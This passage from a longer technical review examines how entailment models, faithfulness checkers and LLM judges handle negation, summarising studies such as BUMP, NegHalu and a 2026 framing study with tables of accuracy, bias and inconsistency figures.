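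These models accepted unsupported denials instead of rejecting every claim with "not", perhaps because RTE has so few negations that they learned to ignore the word. The original pairs came partly from RTE's training data, so the models may also have memorized the labels of the unedited pairs. An entailment model can wrongly accept or wrongly reject negated claims, and its training data affect which error is more common.

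### Further training on negation

Training on some of the new pairs improved accuracy much more on RTE and SNLI than on MultiNLI. When Hossain and colleagues added 70 percent of the pairs to the training data and tested on the rest, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 64 to 88 percent on RTE, from 52 to 75 percent on SNLI, and from 64 to 67 percent on MultiNLI. Some of the gain on RTE could come from the model learning that "no entailment" is the usual answer for these pairs.

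Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, used a method that needs no labeled data. They took consecutive sentences from Wikipedia and wrote rules to reverse the polarity of the second one. After "The computer screen stayed blank", for example, the model has to recognize that "It didn't display any images" is the real next sentence and "It displayed some images" is not. The rules add a negation in half of the cases and remove one in the other half, so the presence of "not" doesn't reveal the answer. The models learned from 500,000 to 1 million sentence pairs before the usual training on each dataset. Their accuracy on Hossain and colleagues' negated pairs changed as follows:

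| Model | RTE | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 52.7 → 74.5% | 44.8 → 47.4% | 63.5 → 65.0% |
| BERT-large | 53.4 → 78.9% | 50.0 → 52.7% | 67.5 → 67.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 58.7 → 78.7% | 55.2 → 54.6% | 67.1 → 66.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.7 → 87.2% | 56.0 → 56.5% | 69.9 → 69.9% |

The large gains on RTE are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "no entailment" would score 78.9 percent. Only RoBERTa-large scored higher, and it had already done so before the extra training. On SNLI and MultiNLI, the method made little difference.

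Some newer language models read simple negations almost perfectly. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small models on statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA", asking whether a claim was true, false or impossible to determine. Qwen3-8B was close to perfect when the statement and claim described the same event, whichever was negative. It also scored 99 percent when two irrelevant statements accompanied the relevant one. Four of the seven models scored below 60 percent when the claim described a different event, so they often failed to recognize that a statement was irrelevant. The test sentences follow a fixed pattern and use only "did not" for negation, so they are much easier than the sentences in a real summary.

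### Reversed claims in BUMP

The tests so far measure entailment models on sentence pairs, while *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tested complete faithfulness checks on 889 pairs of news summaries. Crowd workers created each pair by taking a summary from a news dataset and introducing one error with as small an edit as possible. They had to make a particular type of error for 693 pairs and could choose the type for the other 196.

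BUMP has no separate error type for negation. Most of the clear reversals are predicate errors, which make the summary wrong about what happened. In one pair, a soccer player who "urged" a teammate to sign a new contract becomes one who "discouraged" him. The instructions to workers also give the examples of "approved" changed to "rejected" and "left" changed to "joined". But predicate errors also include changes that aren't reversals, such as "joined" becoming "purchased", and some reversals count as entity errors, such as "homegrown" players becoming "foreign" ones.

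Ma and colleagues measured consistency, the share of pairs in which a check scores the faulty summary lower than the original. They also computed the ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen original summary scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, even if the two summarize different articles. Guessing would give 50 percent. The table shows results for the 693 pairs with assigned error types and separates predicate errors that use information from the article from those that add something new.

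| Check | Consistency, all errors | Predicate errors from the article | New predicate errors | ROC AUC, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 96.6% | 94.7% | 60.1% |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 79.3% | 86.8% | 71.5% |
| BERTScore | 81.4% | 81.0% | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| SummaC | 68.4% | 61.2% | 67.1% | 55.9% |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2% | 51.7% | 63.2% | 53.2% |
| BLEU | 66.1% | 39.7% | 61.8% | 50.6% |
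| Q2 | 65.7% | 49.1% | 59.2% | 64.2% |
| FactCC | 59.5% | 49.1% | 60.5% | 57.2% |

FactCC, which uses an entailment model, and Q2, which uses question answering, were designed to check faithfulness but had lower consistency than ROUGE-2 and BLEU. The order was the same for the 196 freely chosen errors, where FactCC scored 48 percent.

ROC AUC is a better guide than this consistency ranking to how well a check would work as a filter, because a filter has to apply one threshold to summaries of different articles. Consistency, like accuracy on DEMETR, gives credit for any drop in score. By ROC AUC, Q2 ranked second among the 12 checks, FactCC was ahead of both ROUGE and BLEU, and BLEU was almost at chance. BARTScore, which measures how likely a summarization model would be to write the summary, ranked first in consistency but fifth in ROC AUC.

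Ma and colleagues do not report how many predicate errors are reversals, so the figures for this category are not detection rates for polarity flips. All 12 checks scored the summary with "discouraged" lower than the original. Only eight caught a subtler change to the same summary, in which the player "is considering signing" a contract he had already signed.

### Correct rewordings with an added negation

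Ramprasad and Wallace tested the opposite case, in which a negation enters the text but the meaning stays the same. They started from summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with their sources and corrected with small edits. A good check should score the corrected version higher. They also had a language model rewrite the faulty summaries without changing any facts, using methods such as paraphrasing, simplifying or reordering. One prompt asked for "introducing negation in a way that preserves the original meaning". None of these rewrites should change the score much.

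The comparison covered six checks, including SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval, which asks a trained language model a yes-or-no question. The sixth prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rate each summary's consistency with the source. MiniCheck and UniEval were especially sensitive to the added negations, which often lowered their scores. GPT-4o-mini was somewhat sensitive too, but it was steadier overall and still scored the corrected summaries higher.

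One original sentence was "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day". In the rewrite, the author "did not realize" that the test "was not on the day they thought". The two are close in meaning, but the double negation is harder to follow and makes it clearer that the test was on another day. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only some of the rewrites, so a few may have changed the facts.

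The experiment shows that a negation can lower a summary's score without adding an error. The lower scores for these rewrites are not strictly false alarms, because each summary already contained an error, but the same reduction could push a correct summary below the threshold. Similarity scores have the opposite problem, since they mainly produce false passes. A stricter threshold would reject more reversed sentences, but also more correct summaries that contain a negation.

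Mujahid and colleagues found similar weaknesses with long documents. They used GPT-4o to add meaning-preserving negations to summaries of science fiction stories and European court judgments, and to answers based on computer science papers. UniEval handled the negations badly in all three collections. A newer, larger version of MiniCheck changed its scores very little for most kinds of rewording but did poorly on negations, especially in the legal texts. AlignScore's scores for the legal texts dropped sharply with negations, but also with paraphrases. Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment model to check that the rewrites kept their meaning, and that model could itself misread the added negations.

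GPT-4o-mini showed a different weakness when Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to support a false claim. Each article came with two summaries, one that matched the altered text and one that was true but unsupported by it. The model rated the unsupported summary higher in about 3 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent when the article was accurate. If a source wrongly states that a drug is safe, such a check could therefore accept "not safe" because it matches what the model learned in training.

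### The missing test of flipped claims

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often current checkers accept claims whose polarity has flipped. The gap matters because developers still rely on these checkers. *PrefixNLI* (2025), for example, describes MiniCheck as the best model of its size for factual consistency. The newer negation tests of MiniCheck and AlignScore use only rewordings that keep the meaning, so they don't measure whether the checkers accept false claims. BUMP contains some reversals but predates both checkers.

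*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) describes a search-engine benchmark that offers suitable material for challenge sets. For each claim, a language model writes an opposite, such that the two cannot both be true, and edits the supporting document to match it. In one case, the model changes a passage stating that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal to say that the count often stays high after the infection has cleared. A separate model confirms that the edited document supports the new claim and no longer supports the old one.

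Each item therefore has two claims and two documents, which make four claim-document pairs. A faithfulness checker should accept the two pairs in which the claim matches the document and reject the other two. A program that compared only topics, or rejected every claim with a "not", would get half the pairs wrong, because it would give a claim the same verdict for both documents.

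## LLM judges given negated text

LLM judges can misread a negation in their instructions or in the text they judge. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) changed only the judged text in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*. They took items that existing benchmarks label as hallucinated or faithful and had OpenAI's GPT-4o add "not" once to each item to flip its label.

For example, in a dialogue about Bayern Munich, negating a remark that the team plays football turned a faithful reply into a hallucination. Negating a wrong answer about a film's cast, "The Messenger starred Michael Sheen", produced "The Messenger did not star Michael Sheen", which counts as faithful.

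### How the items were made

The items come from three benchmarks. HaluEval contains dialogue replies, summaries and answers to questions. BamBoo contains statements about research papers, and SelfCheckGPT-WikiBio contains sentences from machine-written biographies.

GPT-4o edited 6,257 items. Three copies of the same model, set to different levels of randomness, then checked whether each edit was a logical negation and whether the new label fitted it. One rejected edit changed "American" to "American, not British", which adds a "not" without reversing the meaning. Seo and colleagues kept only edits that all three copies approved on both counts, and balanced the labels in HaluEval and the biographies. They read the remaining 1,950 items themselves, corrected 27 that were nonsensical or false, and removed two double negations. In the resulting dataset, NegHalu, each negated text has the opposite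 label from its original.

Four models judged both versions. These are their accuracies on HaluEval before and after the negation, with 400 pairs for each task:

| Model | Question answering | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4825 → 0.4950 | 0.4750 → 0.4625 | 0.6150 → 0.4975 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7650 → 0.5525 | 0.6600 → 0.5175 | 0.7825 → 0.4500 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5900 → 0.5200 | 0.5950 → 0.5125 | 0.7050 → 0.5100 |
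| Qwen3-4B | 0.4425 → 0.2775 | 0.5625 → 0.4675 | 0.7425 → 0.5150 |

All four models are small. The largest has 8 billion parameters, and Seo and colleagues did not have the computing power to test bigger ones. The results are therefore a poor guide to the much larger commercial models that also serve as judges. Large models caught most of the significant changes in Lu and colleagues' radiology tests, but few of those changes were negations.

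### Pairs judged right both times

Most of the accuracies after negation are close to 50 percent, about what guessing would give. Negation flips every label, so a judge that ignored "not" would repeat its earlier verdicts, and its accuracy on the negated texts would be 1 minus its accuracy on the originals. For Llama-3-8B on question answering, that would be 1 − 0.765 = 0.235, far below the 0.5525 it scored.

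The two accuracies also limit how many pairs the judge can have got right both times. Let r be the share of pairs that it judged right both times and w the share that it judged wrong both times. Let b be the share that it got right only before the negation, and c the share that it got right only afterward. Then

accuracy before = r + b

accuracy after = r + c

r + w + b + c = 1

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives

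accuracy before + accuracy after − 1 = r − w

Let r be the share of pairs that Llama-3-8B judged right both times, and w the share it judged wrong both times. On question answering, r − w = 0.765 + 0.5525 − 1 = 0.3175. Since w cannot be negative, r is at least 0.3175, and it cannot exceed the lower of the two accuracies, 0.5525. r is therefore between 32 and 55 percent, or 127 to 221 of the 400 pairs. On dialogue, r is between 23 and 45 percent. The model clearly responded to "not" in many pairs, but on both tasks it misjudged at least 45 percent of the pairs at least once.

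A difference of zero is harder to interpret, because a judge would also get it by ignoring "not", by calling every text hallucinated, or, on average, by guessing at random. Seo and colleagues describe Llama-2-7B as robust to negation because its scores changed little on two of the three tasks. On question answering, its difference is −0.02, but it was right about half the time on the original texts. Its accuracy had little room to fall, so the stable score is no evidence that it understood the negations.

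Qwen3-4B's difference on question answering is −0.28, so it got at least 28 percent of the pairs wrong both times. Some of these errors may be answers in an unusable format, which apparently count as wrong. With no worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B scored only 0.02 on the original HaluEval items, which Seo and colleagues attribute to a failure to follow the instructions.

### A bias toward "hallucinated"

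The judges also rejected a much larger share of texts after negation, which would not happen if they ignored "not". Llama-3-8B called 36 percent of the original biography sentences hallucinated and 89 percent of the negated ones, although the correct share was half in both cases. The other three models also rejected more sentences after negation. On HaluEval, Seo and colleagues found that correct verdicts of "hallucinated" rose by 21 percent across the four models, while correct verdicts of "faithful" fell by 75 percent. These percentages are approximate because the paper's counts for the original texts do not match the accuracies it reports.

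The counts for the negated texts do match and can be converted into rates of false passes and false alarms. The HaluEval figures may include some unusable answers.

| Model | HaluEval: false passes | HaluEval: false alarms | BamBoo: false passes | BamBoo: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16% | 87% | 54% | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30% | 69% | 78% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 94% | 63% | 51% |
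| Qwen3-4B | 22% | 94% | 12% | 82% |

On HaluEval, all four models mostly made false alarms. On BamBoo, Llama-3-8B instead accepted 78 percent of the hallucinated statements. Adding "not" made it stricter there too, but only raised its rejection rate from 6 to 25 percent of the statements. Whether negated text leads to more false alarms or more false passes therefore depends on how strict the judge was to begin with.

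BamBoo also shows how a change in the mix of labels can exaggerate a drop in performance. Seo and colleagues report F1 scores for recognizing faithful statements, and Llama-3-8B's score on one of the two BamBoo tasks fell from 73 to 52. The published figures imply that 179 of the 288 BamBoo statements were faithful before negation and only 109 afterward. A judge that labeled every statement faithful would therefore have dropped from 77 to 55.

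### Does denying a false claim make it faithful?

Some of the false alarms may be reasonable verdicts. The source for the question about *The Messenger* names Robert Sheehan and Lily Cole as its stars and does not mention Michael Sheen. In entailment terms, the claim that Sheen starred in the film could be neutral rather than contradicted, and the denial of a neutral claim is also neutral. A judge that accepts only what the source supports could therefore reject both the claim and its denial. "The Messenger did not star Michael Sheen" is also a poor answer to a question asking which male actor starred in the film.

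Negating a sentence that makes several claims can also create ambiguity. One BamBoo item wrongly describes how a research team generated several summaries of legal opinions and then reranked them. The faithful version says that the approach "does not involve" this. Logically, the denial is true if any part of the description is wrong. But a reader could take it to mean that the team did no reranking, even though the title of the team's paper mentions reranking.

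NegHalu also cannot show whether a judge would accept negations that preserve meaning, because every added "not" is supposed to flip the label. A judge that reversed its usual verdict whenever it saw "not" would be as accurate on the negated text as on the original.

### Examples, reasoning and model editing

Seo and colleagues tried three ways to improve the judges. First, they varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. The set of four examples was balanced between original and negated texts and between the two labels. On the negated HaluEval items, Llama-3-8B scored 0.51 with both two and four examples, while Qwen3-4B improved from 0.42 with two to 0.48 with four.

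Asking the models to reason step by step did not help consistently. Qwen3-4B gained the most on the negated HaluEval items, rising from 0.42 to 0.53 with two examples, while Llama-3-8B stayed at 0.51. On the biographies, all four models scored between 0.48 and 0.51. The biographies may not have been a fair test of step-by-step reasoning. The output limit was five tokens for the biographies and 32 for BamBoo, and if the same limits applied to this experiment, the models had almost no room to write out their reasoning.

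The third method was model editing, which changes selected parameters to store particular facts. Seo and colleagues used it to add negated facts to Llama-3-8B, for example that a certain teen drama belongs to no other genre. Adding 1,000 general facts slightly improved accuracy on negated texts but lowered it on the original biographies. This is unsurprising, since storing more negated facts does not teach a model to compare a negated sentence with its source.

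They also replaced some of the negations in HaluEval with less direct ones. Five percent became expressions such as "hardly" or "fails to", and another 5 percent became words such as "impossible". Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.45 on question answering but rose from 0.45 to 0.52 on dialogue. If only a tenth of the items changed, the 10-point fall would mean the model judged every replaced item correctly before and wrongly afterward, so something else probably differed between the runs.

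### Reversed facts in longer answers

Tests of larger judges go back to 2024, when *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a checklist called FBI. It covers 22 kinds of change to an answer, one of which negates a fact, for example by replacing "will have" with "won't have". GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, wrote 91 answers with negated facts, and students checked that each deserved a lower score than the original. GPT-4-Turbo then also served as the judge.

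| Judge's task | What counts as a miss | Reversals missed |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer without a reference | The reversed answer scores no lower than the original | 46–69% |
| Choose the better of two answers | The judge does not pick the original in both orders | 27–65% |
| Score one answer against the original | The reversed answer gets full marks | 0% |

The ranges cover different prompts. When the judge scored single answers, a plain request for an explanation and a score worked best, and a prompt with a detailed rubric worked worst. The rubric's three-point scale may explain some of the difference, since a judge might detect an error but not deduct a whole point. In six of the 42 misses with the plain prompt, the judge's explanation did mention an error.

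The last row overstates the judge's performance because it counts any deduction as a success. Eleven of the 91 reversed answers scored 9 out of 10, so a developer who accepted scores of 9 or higher would have let 12 percent of them through. The reference still made a large difference, since 76 of the answers scored below 8. With a reference, the judge only has to detect that two texts disagree, rather than recall the fact itself while processing a long answer.

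Other judges of the time were no better without a reference. When scoring single answers, Claude 3 Opus missed 81 percent of the reversals and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 65 percent. Even with a reference, Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading, gave full marks to 41 or 57 percent of the reversed answers, depending on the rubric. All these models are several generations old, so the figures are not estimates of how current judges perform.

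### Recent models asked negated questions

More recent evidence comes from tests in which models answer negated questions instead of judging texts. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built over 105,000 pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". The pairs cover facts, logical reasoning and pictures, and the negated versions use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For each question a model first answered correctly, the researchers checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated version.

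| Model | Same answer repeated |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, performed within the range of the small open models. When models changed their answer, they usually gave something of the right kind, such as another city. They repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, even though knowing the right answer should make it easier to avoid.

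The questions may cause some of the repetition. Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, since almost any word would be a correct answer. A model could treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question the user probably meant. Yoon and colleagues screened the questions for grammar and clear meaning but deliberately allowed unnatural ones. A "not" in a medical summary can rarely be read as a mistake, so the repetition rates do not estimate how often a judge would overlook it.

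### What happens inside the models

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues found in *How Language Models Process Negation* (May 2026) that a "not" can affect a model internally without changing its answer. They tested six open models on sentence openings such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked whether each model scored a correct continuation higher than one that would fit if "not" were removed. The models were right for 92 to 97 percent of the plain sentences but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones.

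Adding "not" shifted the scores in the right direction in at least 95 percent of the pairs, but often by too little to change which answer came first. BERTScore's deductions for negations in DEMETR were also small.

To locate the cause, Zhou and colleagues disabled some of the models' attention modules, which carry information from one word to another. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and some attention modules in the later layers promoted words that were merely related to the topic, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Switching off the later attention modules raised accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5 to 67.8 percent for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent for an early version of Mistral. These are the largest gains the method could find, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results.

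Earlier layers handled the negation better. They first added information about "not" to the word it applied to. Middle layers then promoted words for the alternative, such as "solid" for "not gas", and suppressed words related to "gas" by lowering their scores. Zhou and colleagues found signs of promotion in over 80 percent of the examples and of suppression in over 30 percent.

Yoon and colleagues looked for the components involved in a wider range of questions, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. They found three changes when the question contains a negation:

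- Some attention heads, the individual units of an attention module, retrieve less information about the original answer.
- Other heads strengthen the information about what kind of answer is needed, such as a city.
- Certain neurons promote a favorite answer of that kind, such as Paris.

A model's favorite answer to negated questions is much the same whatever the original answer was. If the favorite is Paris, it is correct when the question asks for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but wrong when the question is about France. Yoon and colleagues confirmed that models were especially likely to repeat their original answer when it was also their most common response to negated questions.

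The same changes occurred when the model failed, but they were weaker. Over a third of one head's attention normally went to words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". A negation cut this share to 9 percent when the model changed its answer, but only to 17 percent when the model repeated its answer. Doubling the effect of the selected neurons changed the answer in 41 percent of the failed cases, which supports the idea that the correction had been too weak.

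Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to competing shortcuts in later layers, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the weakness of the correction. Both can be true, since a competing signal overrides a weak correction more easily. With the shortcuts switched off, all six models in the May study still got about a third of the negated sentences wrong, and weak correction may explain those remaining errors.

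Both findings also fit NegHalu better than the idea that small models fail to register "not" at all. Seo and colleagues found only small differences between the models' intermediate predictions for original and negated texts, and concluded that the models do not clearly recognize the change. But the differences would also be small if the models registered the negation weakly.

### Stronger corrections through training

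Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to train Gemma 3 12B. Their method amplifies the change that a negation already causes in the model's scores until another answer scores highest, by a larger margin if the model was more confident in the original answer. The share of changed answers rose from 58 to 97 percent on the kind of questions used in training and from 47 to 85 percent on the other five sets. The average score on four general tests fell from 78.0 to 77.7 percent.

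Other training methods also stopped the repetition, but less usefully. Training the model to prefer other answers over the original changed every answer on the familiar questions, but only 43 percent of the new answers were of the right kind. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct alternatives kept the right kind of answer, but the model gave the same few answers repeatedly. Both methods would have passed a test that counted only repetitions of the original answer.

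### Why answering and judging can differ

In the October study, GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the models tested and also judged whether the models had repeated their original answers. It repeated its own original answer to 52 percent of the negated questions. On a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers, its verdicts on repetition matched the majority view of three human annotators in 100 of 102 cases. Agreement across all three questions it judged was 96 percent.

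These results are compatible because the tasks are different. To answer the negated question, the model has to reject "Madrid", which the rest of the question strongly suggests, and find another answer. To judge repetition, it only has to check whether two answers in the prompt mean the same thing. If both are "Madrid", the verdict is the same whether or not the model understands "not". The prompt also describes the failure to look for.

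High agreement on this task is therefore weak evidence that a judge can check negated claims. A faithfulness judge is in between, because it can see the source but has to work out how the negation changes the claim. The October study's closest test of this was its question screening, in which GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each negation reversed the whole original question. Its verdicts matched the human majority in 85 percent of 240 cases. The judge was particularly strict about "never", which it often rejected for adding a claim about time. The annotators found the screening difficult too and agreed unanimously in only 77 percent of cases.

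A developer cannot infer a judge's error rate on negated text from how well the same model answers negated questions, or the reverse. Measuring the judge's error rate requires testing it with the same inputs and the same kind of verdict as in actual use.

### Reading a denial and learning from one

A model can also understand a denial in its prompt but learn the denied claim as true when trained on the same text, an effect known since May 2026 as Negation Neglect. Researchers fine-tuned a large Qwen model on documents with invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. Each document began and ended with warnings that the claim was false. With the documents in its prompt, the model affirmed the claims in 15 percent of its answers. After training on them, it affirmed the claims in 89 percent, almost as often as after training without the warnings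 (92 percent). Putting the denial in the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", reduced this to 0 and 7 percent for the two claims tested. Training a judge on fact-checking articles that repeat a rumor and then call it false might therefore lead it to accept the rumor when it has no source to compare. This is an inference, since the experiments did not test automated checkers, which developers often train on pairs of texts with a verdict to predict rather than on whole documents.

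## LLM judges asked negated questions

A developer who uses an LLM judge to find toxic comments can ask both "Is this toxic?" and "Is this non-toxic?" about the same comment. The right answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so a judge that gives the same answer to both has made exactly one mistake. Unlike the tests with negated text, this test needs no human labels, because the developer can detect the mistake without knowing whether the comment is toxic.

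The two questions must be exact complements. "Is this polite?" and "Is this rude?" would not work, because many comments are neither.

### Contradictions in four judging tasks

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 LLM judges with pairs of opposite questions. The judges decided whether answers were truthful, comments were toxic and sentences were grammatical, with 1,000 texts for each task. They also judged 300 responses for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. Each time, the judge wrote a one-sentence rationale and then answered "yes" or "no".

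If YY is the share of texts for which a judge answers "yes" to both questions, and NN is the share for which it answers "no" to both, then

inconsistency = YY + NN

A judge that tossed a coin for every answer would score about 50 percent. The table gives the inconsistency of nine of the judges. Its last column shows how many percentage points the share of "yes" answers was above or below 50 percent.

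| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Lean toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | 22.6% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
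| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% | −1.4 |

Every judge gave contradictory answers on every task, although the larger models generally did so much less often. Chance variation between runs explains little of the inconsistency. When Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the same prompt three times, its answers differed for only 0.8 percent of the texts.

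An average can hide a serious weakness on one task. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 2.1 percent of the toxicity items but 10.7 percent of the jailbreak items (32 of 300). Qwen 2.5 14B handled "grammatically incorrect" well but contradicted itself on 709 of 1,000 comments when asked about "non-toxic" text. Overlooking the "non-" is a more likely explanation than a simple habit of answering "no", which cannot account for the model's overall lean of 3.5 points toward "no". If all 709 contradictions had been double noes, the lean would have been at least 6.8 points. A judge that overlooked the "non-" would answer "yes" twice for toxic comments and "no" twice for harmless ones, and these contradictions would largely cancel out in the lean because the dataset contains equal numbers of each kind of comment.

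For the same reason, a lean close to zero does not make a judge reliable. Llama 3.2 1B had the smallest lean of the 14 judges but the highest average inconsistency.

The jailbreak questions produced the most contradictions on average, narrowly ahead of the truthfulness questions. The jailbreak questions asked whether a response "provided" or "avoided" concrete guidance toward a forbidden goal, which leaves the judge to decide how specific guidance must be to count as concrete. GPT-5's rationales show that its standard changed with the wording of the question. One response described a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. Asked whether the response provided concrete guidance, GPT-5 answered "yes" and pointed to specific design elements such as realistic missions. Asked whether the response avoided such guidance, it also answered "yes", because the description was only high-level.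 For a plan to steal from a charity, it answered "no" to both questions, again for incompatible reasons.

### How a lean becomes a false pass or a false alarm

Each consistent pair contains one "yes" and one "no", so only contradictory pairs can move the share of "yes" answers away from half:

lean = (YY − NN) / 2

This formula uses a judge's inconsistency and lean to calculate how many of its contradictions were double yeses and how many were double noes. GPT-5 contradicted itself on about 156 of the 3,300 texts, and its lean of −1.4 points implies roughly 124 double noes and 32 double yeses. Llama 3.3 70B contradicted itself on about 277, with roughly 218 double yeses. Each judge's contradictions were mostly of one type, but the leans look small because most pairs were consistent.

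All four OpenAI models leaned toward "no" and all four Llama models toward "yes", while the Qwen models were split. Hwang and colleagues found that the lean also varied by task, with judges more inclined to answer "yes" about toxicity and grammar, and "no" about jailbreaks and truthfulness.

Suppose an LLM judge that leans toward "no" is given 100 toxic and 100 harmless comments. It classifies 90 of each correctly and with high confidence. It is uncertain about the other 20 and answers "no" whatever the question.

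| Undecided comments | "Is this toxic?" "No" | "Is this non-toxic?" "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 toxic | 10 false passes | Correctly rejected |
| 10 harmless | Correctly accepted | 10 false alarms |

The judge is 95 percent accurate with either question, but it leans toward "no", so all its errors are false passes with the negated question and false alarms with "Is this answer truthful?", where "yes" means that the text passes. A judge that leans toward "yes" makes the opposite errors. A developer therefore has to know both which way a judge leans and whether "yes" means accept or reject.

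Earlier work does not establish whether a new judge will lean toward "yes" or "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favored "yes" and others "no", and it cites a test with nearly 38,000 question variations in which models tended to answer "no" in English. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that format also matters, with models more likely to answer negatively when a question requires "yes" or "no" than when it tests the same knowledge with multiple choices. A lean measured on affirmative questions also does not carry over to negative ones. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), all the models leaned toward "no" on plain questions, by 11 points on average, but on negative questions the leans varied widely across models and some changed direction.

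Newer models still show this tendency. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models whether they approved of an action in a moral dilemma and whether they opposed it. Huang also varied the order of the answer options, because a model that seems to prefer "no" may instead prefer the option listed last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the strongest bias, at 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, with 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward the last option. Turning on reasoning reduced the total by 0.70. Every model tested had at least one measurable bias of this kind, and the newest were not consistently better.

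### When the scoring creates the contradiction

A test that reverses questions must account for the correct answers reversing too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) was designed to measure whether judges give the same verdict when a developer rewords the instructions. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which a judge gives identical answers. In the first version, from April 2026, four of the five prompts for checking facts used "yes" for an accurate response. The fifth asked whether the response contained factual errors, so "yes" meant it was inaccurate.

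A judge that interpreted both questions correctly would answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, which the score would count as a contradiction. Five prompts form ten pairs, four of which include the reversed prompt, so a perfect judge would appear to contradict itself about 40 percent of the time. Bellibatlu removed six of the 125 pairs because a language model had labeled their prompts as not equivalent. Eight of the nine judges then had an apparent inconsistency of about 37 percent, which matches 44 reversed pairs out of the remaining 119. After Bellibatlu corrected for the reversed answers, these eight judges were consistent on every pair. The ninth, a Mistral model, rose from 71 to 88 percent consistency, so some of its contradictions were real.

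The eight judges came from six companies, yet their rates were within a fraction of a percentage point of each other. Different models are unlikely to share a weakness that closely, and Bellibatlu concluded that the rate must come from the test, not the models. He later withdrew the data behind the 37 percent figure but kept this explanation, and he removed reversed prompts from the benchmark.

Hwang and colleagues avoid this flaw by counting identical answers to opposite questions as errors. Their error rates range from 2 to 92 percent, depending on the judge and task. The perfect corrected scores in *JudgeSense* are compatible with these results. Bellibatlu's reversed prompt stated that "no" meant accurate and "yes" meant errors, which may have made it easier to follow than a bare "Is the answer not truthful?"

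Some of the contradictions in the framing study could be a reaction to any change in wording, with or without a negation. The revised version of *JudgeSense* tests 25 judges with pairs of prompts whose answers mean the same thing. When judges checked facts, rewording the prompt lowered their agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points compared with repeating the identical prompt. In the framing study, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini contradicted themselves on about 6 percent of the truthfulness items, which come from the same set of questions about common misconceptions as the *JudgeSense* items. The two studies used different judges, so subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless. A second affirmative wording would have separated the effect of negation from that of rewording, but Hwang and colleagues compared reversed questions only with exact repeats. The weaker judges were much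 too inconsistent for ordinary rewording to be a likely cause.

### Agreeing that someone "should not" act

In *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, an audit first published in January 2026, Elkins and Chun presented 16 models with 14 ethical dilemmas, such as whether a repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal, either "They should rob the store" or "They should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted a model as endorsing the robbery if it agreed with the first proposal or disagreed with the second.

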